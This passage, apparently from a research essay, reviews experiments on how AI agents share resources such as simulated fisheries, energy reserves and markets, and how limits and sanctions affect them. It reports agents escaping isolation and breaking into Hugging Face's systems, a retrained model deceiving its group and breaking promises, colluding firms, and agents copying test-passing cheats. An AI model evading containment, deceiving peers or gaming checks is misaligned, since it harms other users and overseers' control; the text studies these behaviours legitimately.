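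*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) also proposes placing matched groups of agents under different rules. It opens with an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI had meant about 1,200 agents to work in isolation during cybersecurity tests, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn more about the tests. The incident shows that agents in a group can do things they would be unlikely to manage alone, but it is weak evidence for the sixth-user argument, because a break-in is wrong whoever commits it and a per-act rule can forbid it. The queues at curl are better evidence, because most of the acts there were acceptable.

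### Why not simply set a quota?

A platform that controls access could enforce a hard limit instead of relying on an institution. If a gate on the lake closes once the users have landed a total of 50 tons, adding more users cannot ruin the lake, no matter how many join.

This is probably enough for the API credits. One organisation owns the pool, runs all the agents and can count every call, so it can give each agent a budget, keep some credits in reserve and change the budgets when needs change. Meetings, votes and graduated sanctions would only slow this down.

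Many real quotas limit each user but not the total. GitHub, which hosts most free-software projects' code, now lets a project limit how many pull requests, or proposed changes, an outside contributor may have open at once. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that pull requests from a contributor's AI agent count towards that person's limit, so running more agents does not raise it. Maintainers of several busy projects welcomed the feature. Developers now merge over 90 million pull requests a month, up from about 25 million in January 2023, but a person still takes about as long to review one.

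But a project that allows each contributor three changes may still face 3,000 if it has a thousand contributors. GitHub also admits that the limit doesn't stop somebody from sending changes to hundreds of projects at once. Only GitHub can see every project's queue, and it is exploring controls that would work across projects.

A cap can also lead agents to ask for more than they need. In another experiment by Abdullah X, four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and no agent could get more than 30. Among agents that needed less than 30, none of 256 asked for exactly 30 when the cap was hidden, and seven did when they could see it. When agents were told to maximise everyone's welfare, showing the cap raised the number from two to 16. These effects are small, and they disappeared when agents got a short reminder to request only what the task needed. A more basic weakness was that four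 agents asking for 30 units each would request 120 in total, more than the 100 available.

The curl team set the strictest possible quota by accepting no vulnerability reports in July 2026, much as a Japanese village closed its mountainside for part of the year. Stenberg (2026) reports in *What the bliss taught us* that the maintainers recovered their energy, caught up on neglected work and faced no emergency, though he could not yet rule out that attackers had benefited. The team feared a flood of reports when it reopened, but Stenberg's weekly email of 8 August 2026 records only seven in the first week, close to the rate in May.

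By early September the team again had an "extensive queue", most of it from a single AI security company, and had paused its assessments before a release, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 5 September 2026. Closing for a month gives people a rest, but it does not settle how many reports they should handle in a normal month or whose should come first. It also shuts out urgent reports along with trivial ones.

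Charging for access would sort the reports by how much their senders cared. Stenberg decided against a fee in January because international payments are extra work and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. Wikimedia, by contrast, has made paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. *Mining the commons*, an article on those deals, finds them uncomfortably close to enclosure, the fencing of shared land for private gain.

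An institution can therefore improve a quota when people disagree about the limit, when the right limit changes, or when some uses deserve priority. It gives people a way to measure the resource, hear objections and revise the limit. Such an institution is unnecessary if one owner can set the quota correctly and enforce it on everyone.

### Why not train agents to hold back?

The other alternative is to change the agents. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that agents should be prosocial, meaning that they care about others' results as well as their own. In their model, an agent tries to maximise

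V = u + λW,

where u is its own payoff, W is the total payoff of everyone including itself, and λ (lambda) is the weight it gives to that total. A selfish agent has a λ of zero.

In the lake example, one of five users who takes an eleventh ton gains a net 0.6 tons, while the group as a whole loses a net 1 ton. If he gives the group's loss a weight of λ, the extra ton is worth 0.6 − λ to him, and he leaves it in the water if λ is above 0.6. With a hundred users sharing the later cut, λ would have to be above 0.98.

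Huang and colleagues also prove that rules alone can fall short. Suppose the fish double in good seasons but grow by only half in bad ones. To get the lake back to 100 tons, the users can take 50 tons in a good season and about 33 in a bad one. If the users can tell the seasons apart but the people enforcing the rule cannot, the rule has to set one limit for both, which will be too low in good seasons or too high in bad ones. Prosocial users would adjust their catch to the season by themselves. However, the proof assumes that in some situations no available rule can make the best outcome stable among selfish agents, and the loss follows almost directly from that assumption. The result's practical importance depends on how often real resources are like this, and rules are much easier to write for a server that counts every request than for a fishery.

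Their experiments used five language models. In one prisoner's dilemma, a contract could require cooperation but could not cover how much effort each agent made. With enforced contracts, agents told to be selfish reached the best joint outcome in 39 per cent of games, while agents told to be prosocial reached it in almost all. When contracts could cover everything that mattered, the gap was small enough to be chance. The same results also show that rules can help. Agents with neither instruction reached the best outcome in only 9 per cent of games without a contract, but in 87 per cent with an enforced one.

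In a simulated fishery, the most prosocial groups of agents sustained the fish stock about four months longer than the least prosocial ones, and being prosocial helped more than having contracts did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to contracts because the agents wrote their own and often set the limits too low.

Huang and colleagues made the agents prosocial by adding an instruction to the prompt, without any special training. An operator can delete that instruction, and without it four of the five models behaved as if λ were about zero. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* notes that prosocial prompts and training can help when model providers and users choose to use them. An operator whose agent does better by taking more has a reason not to use them.

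Agents that try to serve the group also need information and coordination. When Abdullah X told agents running GPT-4.1 Mini to maximise total welfare instead of their own payoffs, the average efficiency of the shared computing system fell from 99.7 to 82.5 per cent. Some agents reasoned that serving the group justified asking for more than their own task needed, and several did so at once. He found this after the main analysis and in a single model, so it needs a proper test.

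An institution adds little if one operator runs every agent, has checked that they all hold back from overusing the resource, and lets them see its state. It matters more when outsiders can join. Huang and colleagues concede that one selfish agent can cause a collapse and will do better than the others until then. They suggest that agents could inspect a newcomer's source code for prosociality before letting it join. This would require a rule about who may use the resource and somebody to check newcomers against it, so a group that relied on trained restraint would still need part of an institution. Huang and two of those colleagues, Truong and Jin, also signed the position paper that calls for institutional design.

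## How do AI agents treat a shared resource when no institution restrains them?

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind gave twelve software agents a shared orchard and no rules. They based the game on the grid that Janssen's team had used with people. The agents learned by trial and error which behaviour earned them more apples. Apples grew back faster where more were left, and a patch picked bare stayed bare until the game restarted. The agents could not talk, but each could fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps of the 1,000-step game.

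An agent that had a small map to itself learned to leave enough apples to regrow. Twelve agents sharing an orchard moved at random at first, which left plenty of apples. After about 900 games they had become skilled pickers, and they were soon stripping the orchard about halfway through each game. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

The orchard recovered because the agents started to fight. They learned to tag rivals when apples were scarce, and later when apples were plentiful too. With several tagged agents out of the game at any moment, the apples had time to regrow, and the harvest rose slightly above its original level. In another version, only one agent could tag. It took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested there sustainably while they exhausted the rest of the map. When every agent could tag and the map had walled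 areas with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard an area took most of the apples for a long time. The result resembles Hardin's remedy of private property, including the injustice he admitted it involves.

### The same lake, with language models

Those agents started out knowing nothing, whereas language models have read a great deal about fishing, fairness and arithmetic, so they might do better. To test this, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim, described in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Its fishery works like the five-user lake in the first section, with one round a month. The agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. A run ends after 12 months, or earlier if the stock falls below 5 tons. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

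The instructions avoided encouraging either greed or cooperation. Each model played 15 runs, five in each scenario.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen 110B | 20% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Agents that emptied the lake in the first month got an average of 20 tons each, whereas fishing at the sustainable yield for a year would have given them 120 tons each. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated key experiments and confirmed the gap between large and small models.

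Talking helped the agents restrain their use of the resource, as it had helped people in laboratory experiments. When Piatti and colleagues stopped the four most successful models from communicating, the agents overused the resource by 22 per cent more. Nearly all the agents' remarks were negotiation or information, and only about 1 per cent were excuses or reprimands, whereas the human players had often scolded cheats.

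Piatti and colleagues think most models failed because they could not work out how their catches would affect the lake over time. Models that did better on separate tests, such as calculating the most the group could take without shrinking the stock, also kept the resource going for longer. This correlation is weak evidence on its own, because stronger models tend to be better at everything. The researchers also added a sentence telling agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount, and the resource lasted four months longer on average. This result supports their explanation more directly.

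### Three ways to empty a lake

A collapse can have different causes, and each calls for a different remedy. Agents may fail to foresee that overfishing will empty the lake. They may foresee it but still take too much because they keep the extra fish. Or they may all be willing to hold back but fail to settle on a common limit.

| Cause | What goes wrong in the lake | What should help |
|---|---|---|
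| Poor foresight | A user does not realise that taking 60 tons leaves less for next month | Telling users the sustainable yield |
| Individual gain | A user knows the limit and takes 12 tons anyway | Changing what users want or what overfishing earns them |
| Failed coordination | Each user would take 10 tons if the others did, but expects them to take more | Letting users talk, or giving them a common way to divide the catch |

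An experiment can separate these causes only if it changes one and holds the others fixed. Removing communication does not quite do this, because agents use it both to work out the limit and to agree on it. Perolat's test with a single agent comes closer. That agent learned restraint when it bore the whole loss itself, so the learning method could handle regrowth. The comparison is still imperfect, because the twelve agents had a larger map and a harder problem.

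### A reserve that patient users would have kept

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether self-interest alone can explain a collapse. Four copies of one model each managed a household with its own power supply and battery. Each household was 2.75 kilowatt-hours short every night (11 across all four) and could draw on a shared reserve. The reserve could hold up to 60 kilowatt-hours and started half full, the level at which it refilled fastest.

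The researchers prompted each agent to keep its own household supplied and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone. Agents could switch off some appliances or put spare energy into the reserve, but they could not communicate. They played 24 rounds without knowing when the game would end. The researchers varied only how fast the reserve refilled, and ran each model ten times at each speed. The table gives the average shortfall below the half-full level, adjusted for wear.

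| Fastest possible refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

Agents that ignored the reserve's condition and drew 2.75 kilowatt-hours every night would also have done no damage in the first row, so the zeros there are not evidence of restraint. At the slowest refill, drawing that amount would empty the reserve in the tenth round, ignoring wear. The models took between 14 and 20 rounds on average, so they held back a little, but they still emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. At least 93 per cent of the energy they then had to take from the public grid came in the second half of the game.

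The researchers compared these results with two calculations. In the first, a social planner chose one policy for all four households to give the group the best service. In the second, under open access, each household did what was best for itself. The planner kept the reserve healthy at every refill speed. The selfish households did too, provided they valued the next round's service at 95 per cent of the present round's, but at 90 per cent they ran the reserve down about as badly as Grok did. The difference compounds, so service ten rounds away is worth 60 per cent of present service at the first rate and 35 per cent at the second.

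Self-interest alone does not explain the collapse, since patient selfish users could have avoided it. But the calculation behind this claim covered only policies that stay the same in every round, and it found only an approximate equilibrium. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also accept that limited planning, a partial grasp of how the reserve refills, and failed coordination could each produce the same decline, and their experiment cannot distinguish between these causes.

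### Changing what the agents want

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed the agents' dispositions but not the simulated lake. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on invented articles, reports and forum posts about people who use AI assistants. One set of documents portrayed these people as mostly helping others (prosocial), and another as mostly exploiting others (antisocial). The copies then played GovSim's fishery, in which each agent's task was to maximise its own long-term income.

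| Members of the group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| Five original models | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
| Five prosocial models | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Five antisocial models | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |
| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |

A single antisocial member ended every run early. It caught 23.3 tons on average in the first month, while each of the others caught 10. In every run its private notes included a plan to mislead the group, and it broke 82 per cent of its promises to limit its catch. In one run it took 30 tons, agreed to a limit of 10, and then planned to take 12 because the others might see such a small excess as a mistake. The lake collapsed in the fourth month. Piatti and colleagues had also found that a greedy newcomer made collapse more likely, though some of their groups survived.

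This is the clearest evidence that a change in disposition can cause a collapse, since the lake, the rules and the chance to talk stayed the same. Like the households with the energy reserve, the antisocial model took so much that it reduced its own long-term income. If it carried out its plans in that run, it caught 69 tons over four months, when restraint would have brought it 120 tons over the year.

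The prosocial groups also did worse than the original models, so training models to be prosocial does not guarantee a better result. The training may have damaged other skills, since some of the retrained models failed to answer in the format the simulation required. Extra training reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

### When the group gets larger

Four or five agents can keep track of one another, but a public database may have thousands of users. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents by asking models for strategies instead of single moves. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described strategies in words and then turned them into short programs. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. The programs then played each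 other without communicating.

In each of the common-pool game's 20 rounds, players either harvested moderately or took twice as much. They saw only how many others had harvested moderately in the previous round. If a single player takes double once, the next round's stock is 16 per cent smaller in a group of four, but only 0.8 per cent smaller in a group of 64. The player doubles its harvest for that round in either group, so overuse in a larger group is safer for the individual and harder for others to notice.

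Group-minded strategies from Claude and GPT did well at every group size when everyone used them, but Gemini's did not. In groups of 64 that used only Gemini's group-minded strategies, total earnings were only halfway between the worst and best possible results. These agents had instructions to serve the group, so the pursuit of individual gain is unlikely to explain the result. They may have misjudged the stock or failed to coordinate, but the game cannot show which.

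Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and a type of prompt and sometimes copied someone who was earning more. After 2,000 generations, earnings in common-pool groups of four were still at 91 per cent of the range, and 56 per cent of users had the group-minded prompt. In groups of 64, earnings were at 15 per cent of the range, and 19 per cent of users had that prompt.

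Cooperation can survive in small groups because some of them contain only cooperators, who then earn enough for others to copy them. If 56 per cent of users are group-minded, about one in ten random groups of four consists entirely of such users, but a group of 64 practically never does. This supports the warning by Reid and colleagues that competition rewards whichever agents take the most. However, the simulation assumes that users care only about earnings and cannot build reputations, so it shows what imitation could lead to but not how soon real users would reach that outcome.

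### Agents that reason alike

Copies of one model tend to reason in the same way, and Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Theory of Scene* that this can make coordination harder. They ran GovSim without communication, using five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 50 games in each scenario. Agents that simply reasoned about the situation kept the resource going for 26.5 per cent of the 12 rounds on average.

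One common remedy is to have each agent predict what the others will do and respond to that. Agents using three versions of this method lasted between 16 and 47 per cent of the game. An agent that predicts heavy harvesting has a reason to harvest first, and its copies reach the same conclusion. They are in an assurance game, in which either restraint or overuse can persist, and their predictions push them towards overuse.

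Yuan and colleagues instead told each agent to ask whether the work was already divided and whether the group needed to share, split or take turns at it. The agents were labelled A0 to A4, and each then took the part that matched its label. Groups using this method lasted 85 per cent of the game. The lake and the payoffs had not changed, which suggests that failed coordination caused many of the earlier collapses.

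The test is imperfect because the instructions also pointed out that what one agent takes is gone for the others. When the researchers removed the question about how the work was divided, agents shared out the whole stock instead of the sustainable yield, and survival fell to 58 per cent. Agents therefore need to know to divide only the sustainable yield, as well as how to divide it.

### Do more capable models do better?

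In GovSim's original results, stronger models clearly did better, but part of that ranking is now out of date. Qwen 72B completed no runs in 2024, while groups of the smaller and newer Qwen3-32B completed all five runs in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues. The comparison somewhat favors the newer model because it played only the fishery, the easiest of the three scenarios. In the same scenario, the fishery collapsed about half the time with OLMo 3.1 32B, another recent open model.

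The benefit of communication seems to have lasted better. Without it, plain agents running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B survived less than half of the fishery game and little more than a month of the river scenario. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version of GovSim in which agents also legislate. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 10.8 rounds and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.8, though results varied widely between runs.

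Extra reasoning has mixed effects. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues raised the reasoning effort at the slowest refill rate, Gemini's average shortfall fell from 46 to 10 per cent. GPT's rose from 39 to 46 per cent, a difference that could be chance, and Grok's hardly changed. Poor foresight is probably not the whole problem, since more reasoning should then have helped all three models.

More sophisticated agents can do worse than simpler ones. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studies a game in which each agent either tries to use a limited resource or holds back. Whether sophistication helped or hurt depended on the capacity per agent. The paper cites an earlier test of the same kind of game with GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the larger and more capable models did worse.

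Capability also differs from willingness to cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. The models differed little in how well they competed and coordinated, but they differed widely in the prisoner's dilemma, where Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano only 1.5 per cent. Which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over several generations. An operator who upgrades to a newer model could therefore get a much less cooperative agent and be unable to tell from its capability scores.

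Some of the cooperation also depended on there being more rounds to play. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round of ten but never in the last, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. On a commons, an agent that behaved like Gemini 3 Pro would cooperate reliably only while it expected to keep sharing the resource with the others.

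In these two-player games, Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time and its larger models about 70 per cent, and GPT-5.4 cooperated far more than GPT-5 Nano. Most of the commons experiments of 2026 used small, cheap models, so their results may understate how much the largest models would cooperate. Testing this would require commons experiments on the largest models, because two-player games do not show how a model would treat a shared resource such as a lake.

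### Have the models read the answer?

A model may cooperate because it recognises a famous game and repeats what people are supposed to do in it. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with the prisoner's dilemma. When the choices were labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models cooperated almost every time, even after the researchers changed the payoffs. This near-total cooperation disappeared in all four models when the labels became "Circle" and "Square", which shows that the models had been responding largely to the word "Cooperate".

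Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, changed the incentives of familiar games so that the well-known answer was no longer the best one. In one bargaining game, a player decides whether to accept a share of 100 points. In the usual version, a player who rejects the offer gets nothing, yet people often reject low offers because they seem unfair. Bin Tareaf gave players 40 points for rejecting, so a player who wanted the most points should have refused anything below 40. Only one of twelve open models set its minimum at 40. Two moved their minimum part of the way towards 40, and two moved it away.

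*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models (2025)* defends the opposite view with evidence from prisoner's dilemma tournaments. The models met opponents and situations that no earlier tournament had contained, and they played in very different styles even though they had presumably read the same literature. The first point is stronger, because the different styles could also come from how each company trains its models to use what they have read. Affonso labelled the choices with neutral letters and still found large differences between models, so familiar labels cannot explain all cooperation. But his prisoner's dilemma kept the textbook payoffs, so a model could still have recognised the game from the numbers.

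None of these tests used a commons, but the problem matters for GovSim. The paper and its code have been public since 2024, and the paper states that five fishers can sustainably catch 10 tons each. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the original models all took exactly 10 tons in the first month, before they had talked. They may have done the easy calculation or seen the answer in training. The agents failed with the energy reserve, which has less familiar numbers.

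Changing the lake's growth rate would help separate the two explanations. If the remaining stock grew by only half each month, as in the bad seasons of the previous section, each user could safely take about 6.7 tons from a full lake. Agents that repeated the published answer and took 10 tons each would leave 50 tons in the first month and 25 in the second, then empty the lake in the third.

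## Do limits, monitoring and sanctions work on AI agents?

When one antisocial model joined four ordinary ones in the simulated fishery, every run ended early. The others could only talk to it, whereas a village could have fined such a member, taken back the catch or expelled them. Other researchers have given AI agents these powers, or built an authority that holds them. If the fishery then survives, the penalty may have deterred the overfishing agent, so that it takes 10 tons instead of 30, or the agent may still take 30 tons while someone else puts the fish back.

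### Putting the fish back

*Restitution Over Deterrence*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a fishery in which one greedy outsider joined a group of language-model agents. The stock fell to zero within two or three rounds despite social pressure. But in GovSim's own earlier test with a greedy newcomer, Piatti and colleagues found that every fishing group survived the year, although the average catch fell from 109 tons per agent to 81.

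The researchers then let the agents vote. If a majority voted to sanction an agent, its catch went back into the lake at once. This improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. Expelling the outsider and returning the catch after a delay both worked less well.

The five-user lake shows how this could happen. Suppose one user takes 30 tons every round and the other four always take 10 each.

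| Tons in the lake at the start of round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| The group expels him after round 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| His catch goes back after the fish have bred | 100 | 90 | 70 | 30 |
| His catch goes back before the fish breed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Expelling an agent that steals fish prevents it from stealing again but doesn't replace the fish it took, so the remaining four have to take less than usual if they want the lake to recover. If the stolen fish are returned late, the lake still lacks the young they would have produced.

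In the last row, the lake stays full although the user never changes his behaviour, so a full lake doesn't show that this rule deters overfishing. Overfishing earns an agent nothing under the rule, but the lake is safe even if the agent never works this out. The paper gives a similar explanation, that formal enforcement works because it does not depend on how agents respond to social pressure. However, two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone.

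Ostrom's principle calls for graduated sanctions, but the vote confiscates the whole catch on a first offence. It also works only when what was taken can be returned. An operator can return unspent API credits to a shared pool, but nobody can give back the hour that a curl maintainer spent reading a report. A majority could also use the vote to confiscate an honest catch.

### A cap on the strongest user

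Some users of a shared resource, such as farmers at the head of a canal, have more power than others. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts a laboratory game that Ostrom designed with James Cox and James Walker. Four agents share a pool of 120 dollars, and whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to a maximum of 120 dollars. In the basic game, all four have equal power and can each take up to 30 dollars per round. In the second version, one agent, the boss, moves last and sees what the others took, but has the same 30-dollar cap. In the third, one agent, the king, also moves last but can take everything that remains.

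Borah ran each game five times per model. The table shows the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds for six of the eleven models.

| Model | Four equals | Boss with a cap | King without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5's groups survived every run under a boss and none under a king, which is the clearest evidence that a cap can help. Across all eleven models, survival was lower than among equals by 34.5 per cent with a boss, 72.7 per cent with a king, and 87.3 per cent with a king who could also lie about the size of the pool.

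The cap helped less than it could have because it was too high. To keep the pool at 120 dollars, the four agents must leave 60, so each can safely take 15. The cap was 30 dollars each, which would have let them empty the pool in one round. Knowing the safe amount did not make up for the high cap. GPT-4o-mini answered every test question about sustainable shares correctly, yet its groups under a king collapsed within two rounds.

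The cap did not fit local conditions, and it is better evidence for Ostrom's principle that rules for taking should fit them than for her principle of graduated sanctions. A sanction follows a violation, and a graduated one grows if the violation continues. The boss, the most powerful agent, cannot exceed the cap, and the cap in the last round is the same whatever the boss took before. Borah lists sanctions among the things the simulation leaves out.

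### Fines that changed what firms did

The clearest evidence that penalties can change AI agents' choices comes from a market experiment. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two language-model firms decided each round how much to produce of two goods. They could compete in both goods, or each could concentrate on one and leave the other to its rival, which keeps prices high. The experiment tests enforcement but not the management of a commons, because there is no shared resource and customers lose when the firms hold back.

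The researchers compared firms with no rules, firms whose prompts banned collusion, and firms under an enforced public rule system. They used three models in six pairings and ran each condition 90 times.

| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The written ban made little difference to collusion, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. The enforced rules reduced collusion in all six pairings. Written instructions sometimes work better than the ban did. In Abdullah X's trials, they stopped every unauthorised transfer of a confidential file.

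Under the enforced rules, a simple program checked the firms' output for signs that they had divided the market. The first time a firm showed these signs, it got a warning. After that it could lose 35 per cent of the round's profit, then 75 per cent, then all of it, and finally its right to produce for several rounds. A firm that went back to competing could earn credits that reduced its penalties. This combines two of Ostrom's principles, monitoring and graduated sanctions.

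The paper's condition for deterrence is the same as Ostrom's, except that it leaves out the value of continued cooperation. The chance of detection times the penalty must be at least as large as the gain. Suppose dividing the market raises a firm's profit from 100 to 120, a gain of 20. The lowest fine would be 42, which deters the firm if the chance of detection is at least about one in two. The highest fine would be the full 120, so a chance of one in six is enough.

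The program changed the quantities firms chose only when it suspended a firm, which happened just 12 times, so most of the improvement must have come from firms choosing differently. But the firms mostly learned from penalties they had received rather than avoiding them from the start. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, 81 of the 90 runs had at least one sanction, and the first took effect in about the fifth round.

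The fines may not fully explain the governed firms' better collusion scores. These firms also got a notice each round that reported their status and advised them how to recover, whereas the written ban never changed. Testing notices without fines would show how much the feedback achieved by itself. The program also penalised the same patterns that the researchers used to score collusion, so firms could have improved their scores by staying just below its thresholds. Total profits fell by 16 per cent, which suggests some real competition, but fines account for part of that fall.

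### Leaving punishment to the agents

In many of Ostrom's cases, the users punished one another. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents would do the same in a public-goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game increased each group's contributions by 60 per cent and divided the total equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

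| Players | Tokens contributed, out of 20 | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier study | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

People mostly punished, while every model chose rewards more often. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understand deterrence. A more charitable explanation is that a reward only moves a token from one player to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens.

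The models that reason at length before answering contributed less than the others, and o1-mini gave five tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions. All the reasoning models were early OpenAI models, so the result may not apply to current ones.

The game cannot show whether sanctions raised contributions, because agents chose whether to join the group with sanctions. The Llama agents contributed almost all their tokens and rarely punished anyone. The o3-mini agents always chose the group with sanctions but contributed only about half their tokens.

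Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, made a more direct comparison by running a game that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had used with students, both with and without a punishment stage. The option to punish did not raise contributions among agents running Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, and some agents punished the contributors. These models are older and mostly small, but the result suggests that penalties that work on people may not work on AI agents.

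Penalties can also be too small. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), when the language model rather than the researchers set the size of penalties, agents that never cooperated took over the population by the second round of the simulation. The model probably set penalties too low to outweigh the gain from cheating.

### A village that does not know its payoffs

Agents in most of these games know exactly what each choice will earn. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, built a fishing village whose agents have to find this out. An agent chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, and its catch is

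α × e × R,

where R is the stock and α is how efficiently the villagers fish. If L tons remain after everyone has fished, the stock in the next round is

L + r × L × (1 − L/K),

where K is the most the lake can hold and r is the growth rate. The agents see neither formula. They see how many fish are in the lake and what they and some of their neighbours recently did and earned, and they must eat a fixed amount each round. Gupta and colleagues used growth rates of 0.2 and 0.6. If a lake that can hold 100 tons has 50 left, it gains 5 tons at the lower rate and 15 at the higher one. The five-user lake would have gained 50, so these villagers have far less room for mistakes.

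Each round, the agents could pay to punish a neighbour, learn from neighbours who earned more, and propose and vote on a shared rule. The village therefore combined monitoring, sanctions and collective choice. A run ended when the stock collapsed, an agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed.

The seven language models differed widely in how long their villages lasted. At the higher growth rate, villages running DeepSeek-R1 lasted the longest, at nearly 50 rounds, while those running GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30. DeepSeek-R1 kept adjusting its target for fishing effort, while GPT-4o hardly changed its initial target. At the lower rate, the smaller models failed early whether the researchers had started them off selfish or altruistic. Altruistic villagers sometimes caught so little that they starved.

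The researchers then removed parts of the institution for three of the models. Villages that could neither vote on a rule nor learn from successful neighbours lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Learning alone raised the average only to 17.6, perhaps because the villagers who earn most in the short run often overfish. Voting alone raised it to 27.1, and the paper's averages imply about 23 for villages with both.

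The study supports collective choice more than it supports sanctions. When Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment halfway through one set of runs, the stock fell faster, but the villagers in those runs followed fixed mathematical rules. The researchers never removed punishment from the villages of language models, so its effect there is unknown.

### When a cheat stays on the record

Ostrom thought that people keep a rule as long as they see most others keeping it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested a similar idea with AI agents that write software. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests used to check its code was faulty, so correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report a task they could not complete. They could read their teammates' earlier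 submissions in a shared record.

Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Seven per cent of its agents cheated when working alone, and 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted.

Catching cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34 per cent of the agents who saw it then cheated. It is hard to know how many would have cheated anyway, because the rate among agents who saw no cheat ranged from almost zero to 44 per cent, depending on the instructions. In another experiment, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and that the cheater had been penalised. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, but either the reversal or the penalty could have caused the drop.

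When a group accepts a cheat, other agents may infer that cheating is allowed. They also see how to cheat, which would explain why they copy rejected cheats as well. Every fisher already knows how to take more fish, so overfishing may spread less easily when others see an offender lose his catch. Vaid's agents shared a record rather than a resource, and nobody has run the same test on a commons.

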